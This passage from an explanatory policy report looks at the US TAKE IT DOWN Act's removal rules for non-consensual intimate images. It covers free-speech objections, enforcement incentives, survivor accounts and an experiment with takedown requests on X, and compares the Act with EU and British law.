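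The Act's text partly supports this objection. A platform risks a large fine if it leaves up a picture it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The removal section has no exception for matters of public concern, although the criminal section does. The removal section also doesn't require the platform to notify the person who posted the picture or hear an appeal, and it sets no penalty for a false request. American copyright law also lets people demand removals, but it gives posters a way to contest a request and makes people liable for knowingly false ones.

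Suppose a post is worth $1 to a platform (an invented figure). If the FTC fined every missed request $53,088, the platform would do best to remove any picture with more than a 1 in 53,000 chance of being abusive, and would have little reason to look at the picture first. If the FTC punished only 1 missed request in 10,000, the expected fine would be about $5, and removal would pay only when the chance was above roughly 1 in 5. Heavier enforcement therefore shortens victims' wait but makes the critics' fear more realistic.

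Supporters can reply that the rule covers a narrow kind of picture, and that a request needs a signature and a statement of good faith. The Act also punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform that refuses an obviously false request is probably safe. Most importantly, wrongly removing a lawful picture is easier to correct than leaving a nude online, because a platform can restore the picture the next day but can't make classmates forget what they saw. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, welcomes the first enforcement as proof that the law is working.

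Survivors describe the opposite problem from the one Miers fears. In interviews for a report by the advocacy groups Equality Now and the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, they said people had repeatedly reposted their pictures. The report calls the largest technology companies "slow and ineffective" at removal, according to The Persistent's *Ongoing, Inconsistent & Harmful*. The report also criticises laws that deal with the first posting but not with what follows. The 13 victims Qiwei and colleagues interviewed had similar complaints. Unlike South Korea's support centre, the Act leaves victims to find each picture themselves before they can ask for its removal.

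An experiment on X suggests that a legal duty can make a platform remove pictures faster. In 2024, before the Act, Qiwei and other researchers posted 50 AI-generated nudes of invented women and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all the pictures in the copyright group within about a day and none of the others within three weeks. The pictures were similar, but a removal law covered only the copyright reports. The test was small and limited to one platform, so it is worth repeating now that such a law covers both kinds of report.

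The free-speech objection is a good reason to improve the rule but not to abandon it. Congress could penalize knowingly false requests and allow appeals after a removal, without giving platforms more time to act. Journalists and campaigners would then have a remedy, and victims would wait no longer than they do today.

### Britain and the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act already has some of these protections. A platform must normally tell users why it removed their post and give them a way to complain, and it must stop processing notices for a time from people who often send plainly unfounded ones. But the law only requires platforms to act on notices in a "timely" way and sets no general deadline in hours. Britain had no 48-hour rule either when the American one was passed, though its government announced plans for one in February 2026.

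The criminal laws also differ, and some of the differences matter for blackmail.

| | United States (federal) | England and Wales | EU minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for threatening to share | 18 months to 3 years | 2 years | At least 1 year |
| Covers realistic fakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers sending to one person | Unclear | Yes | Not necessarily |

In England and Wales, the offences have been in force since January 2024. Sharing includes showing or giving a picture to a single person, so the offences cover a threat to send one to the victim's mother. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the picture exists, so the law can also apply to a bluff. If the offender demands money, prosecutors can charge him with blackmail instead, which carries a much longer maximum sentence.

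A 2024 EU directive on violence against women sets minimum rules that member states must write into their own laws by June 2027. It covers making intimate or manipulated pictures "accessible to the public", and threatening to do so in order to coerce someone. A threat to send a picture only to the victim's parents might fall outside that wording, though countries can go further, and many already have laws against blackmail.
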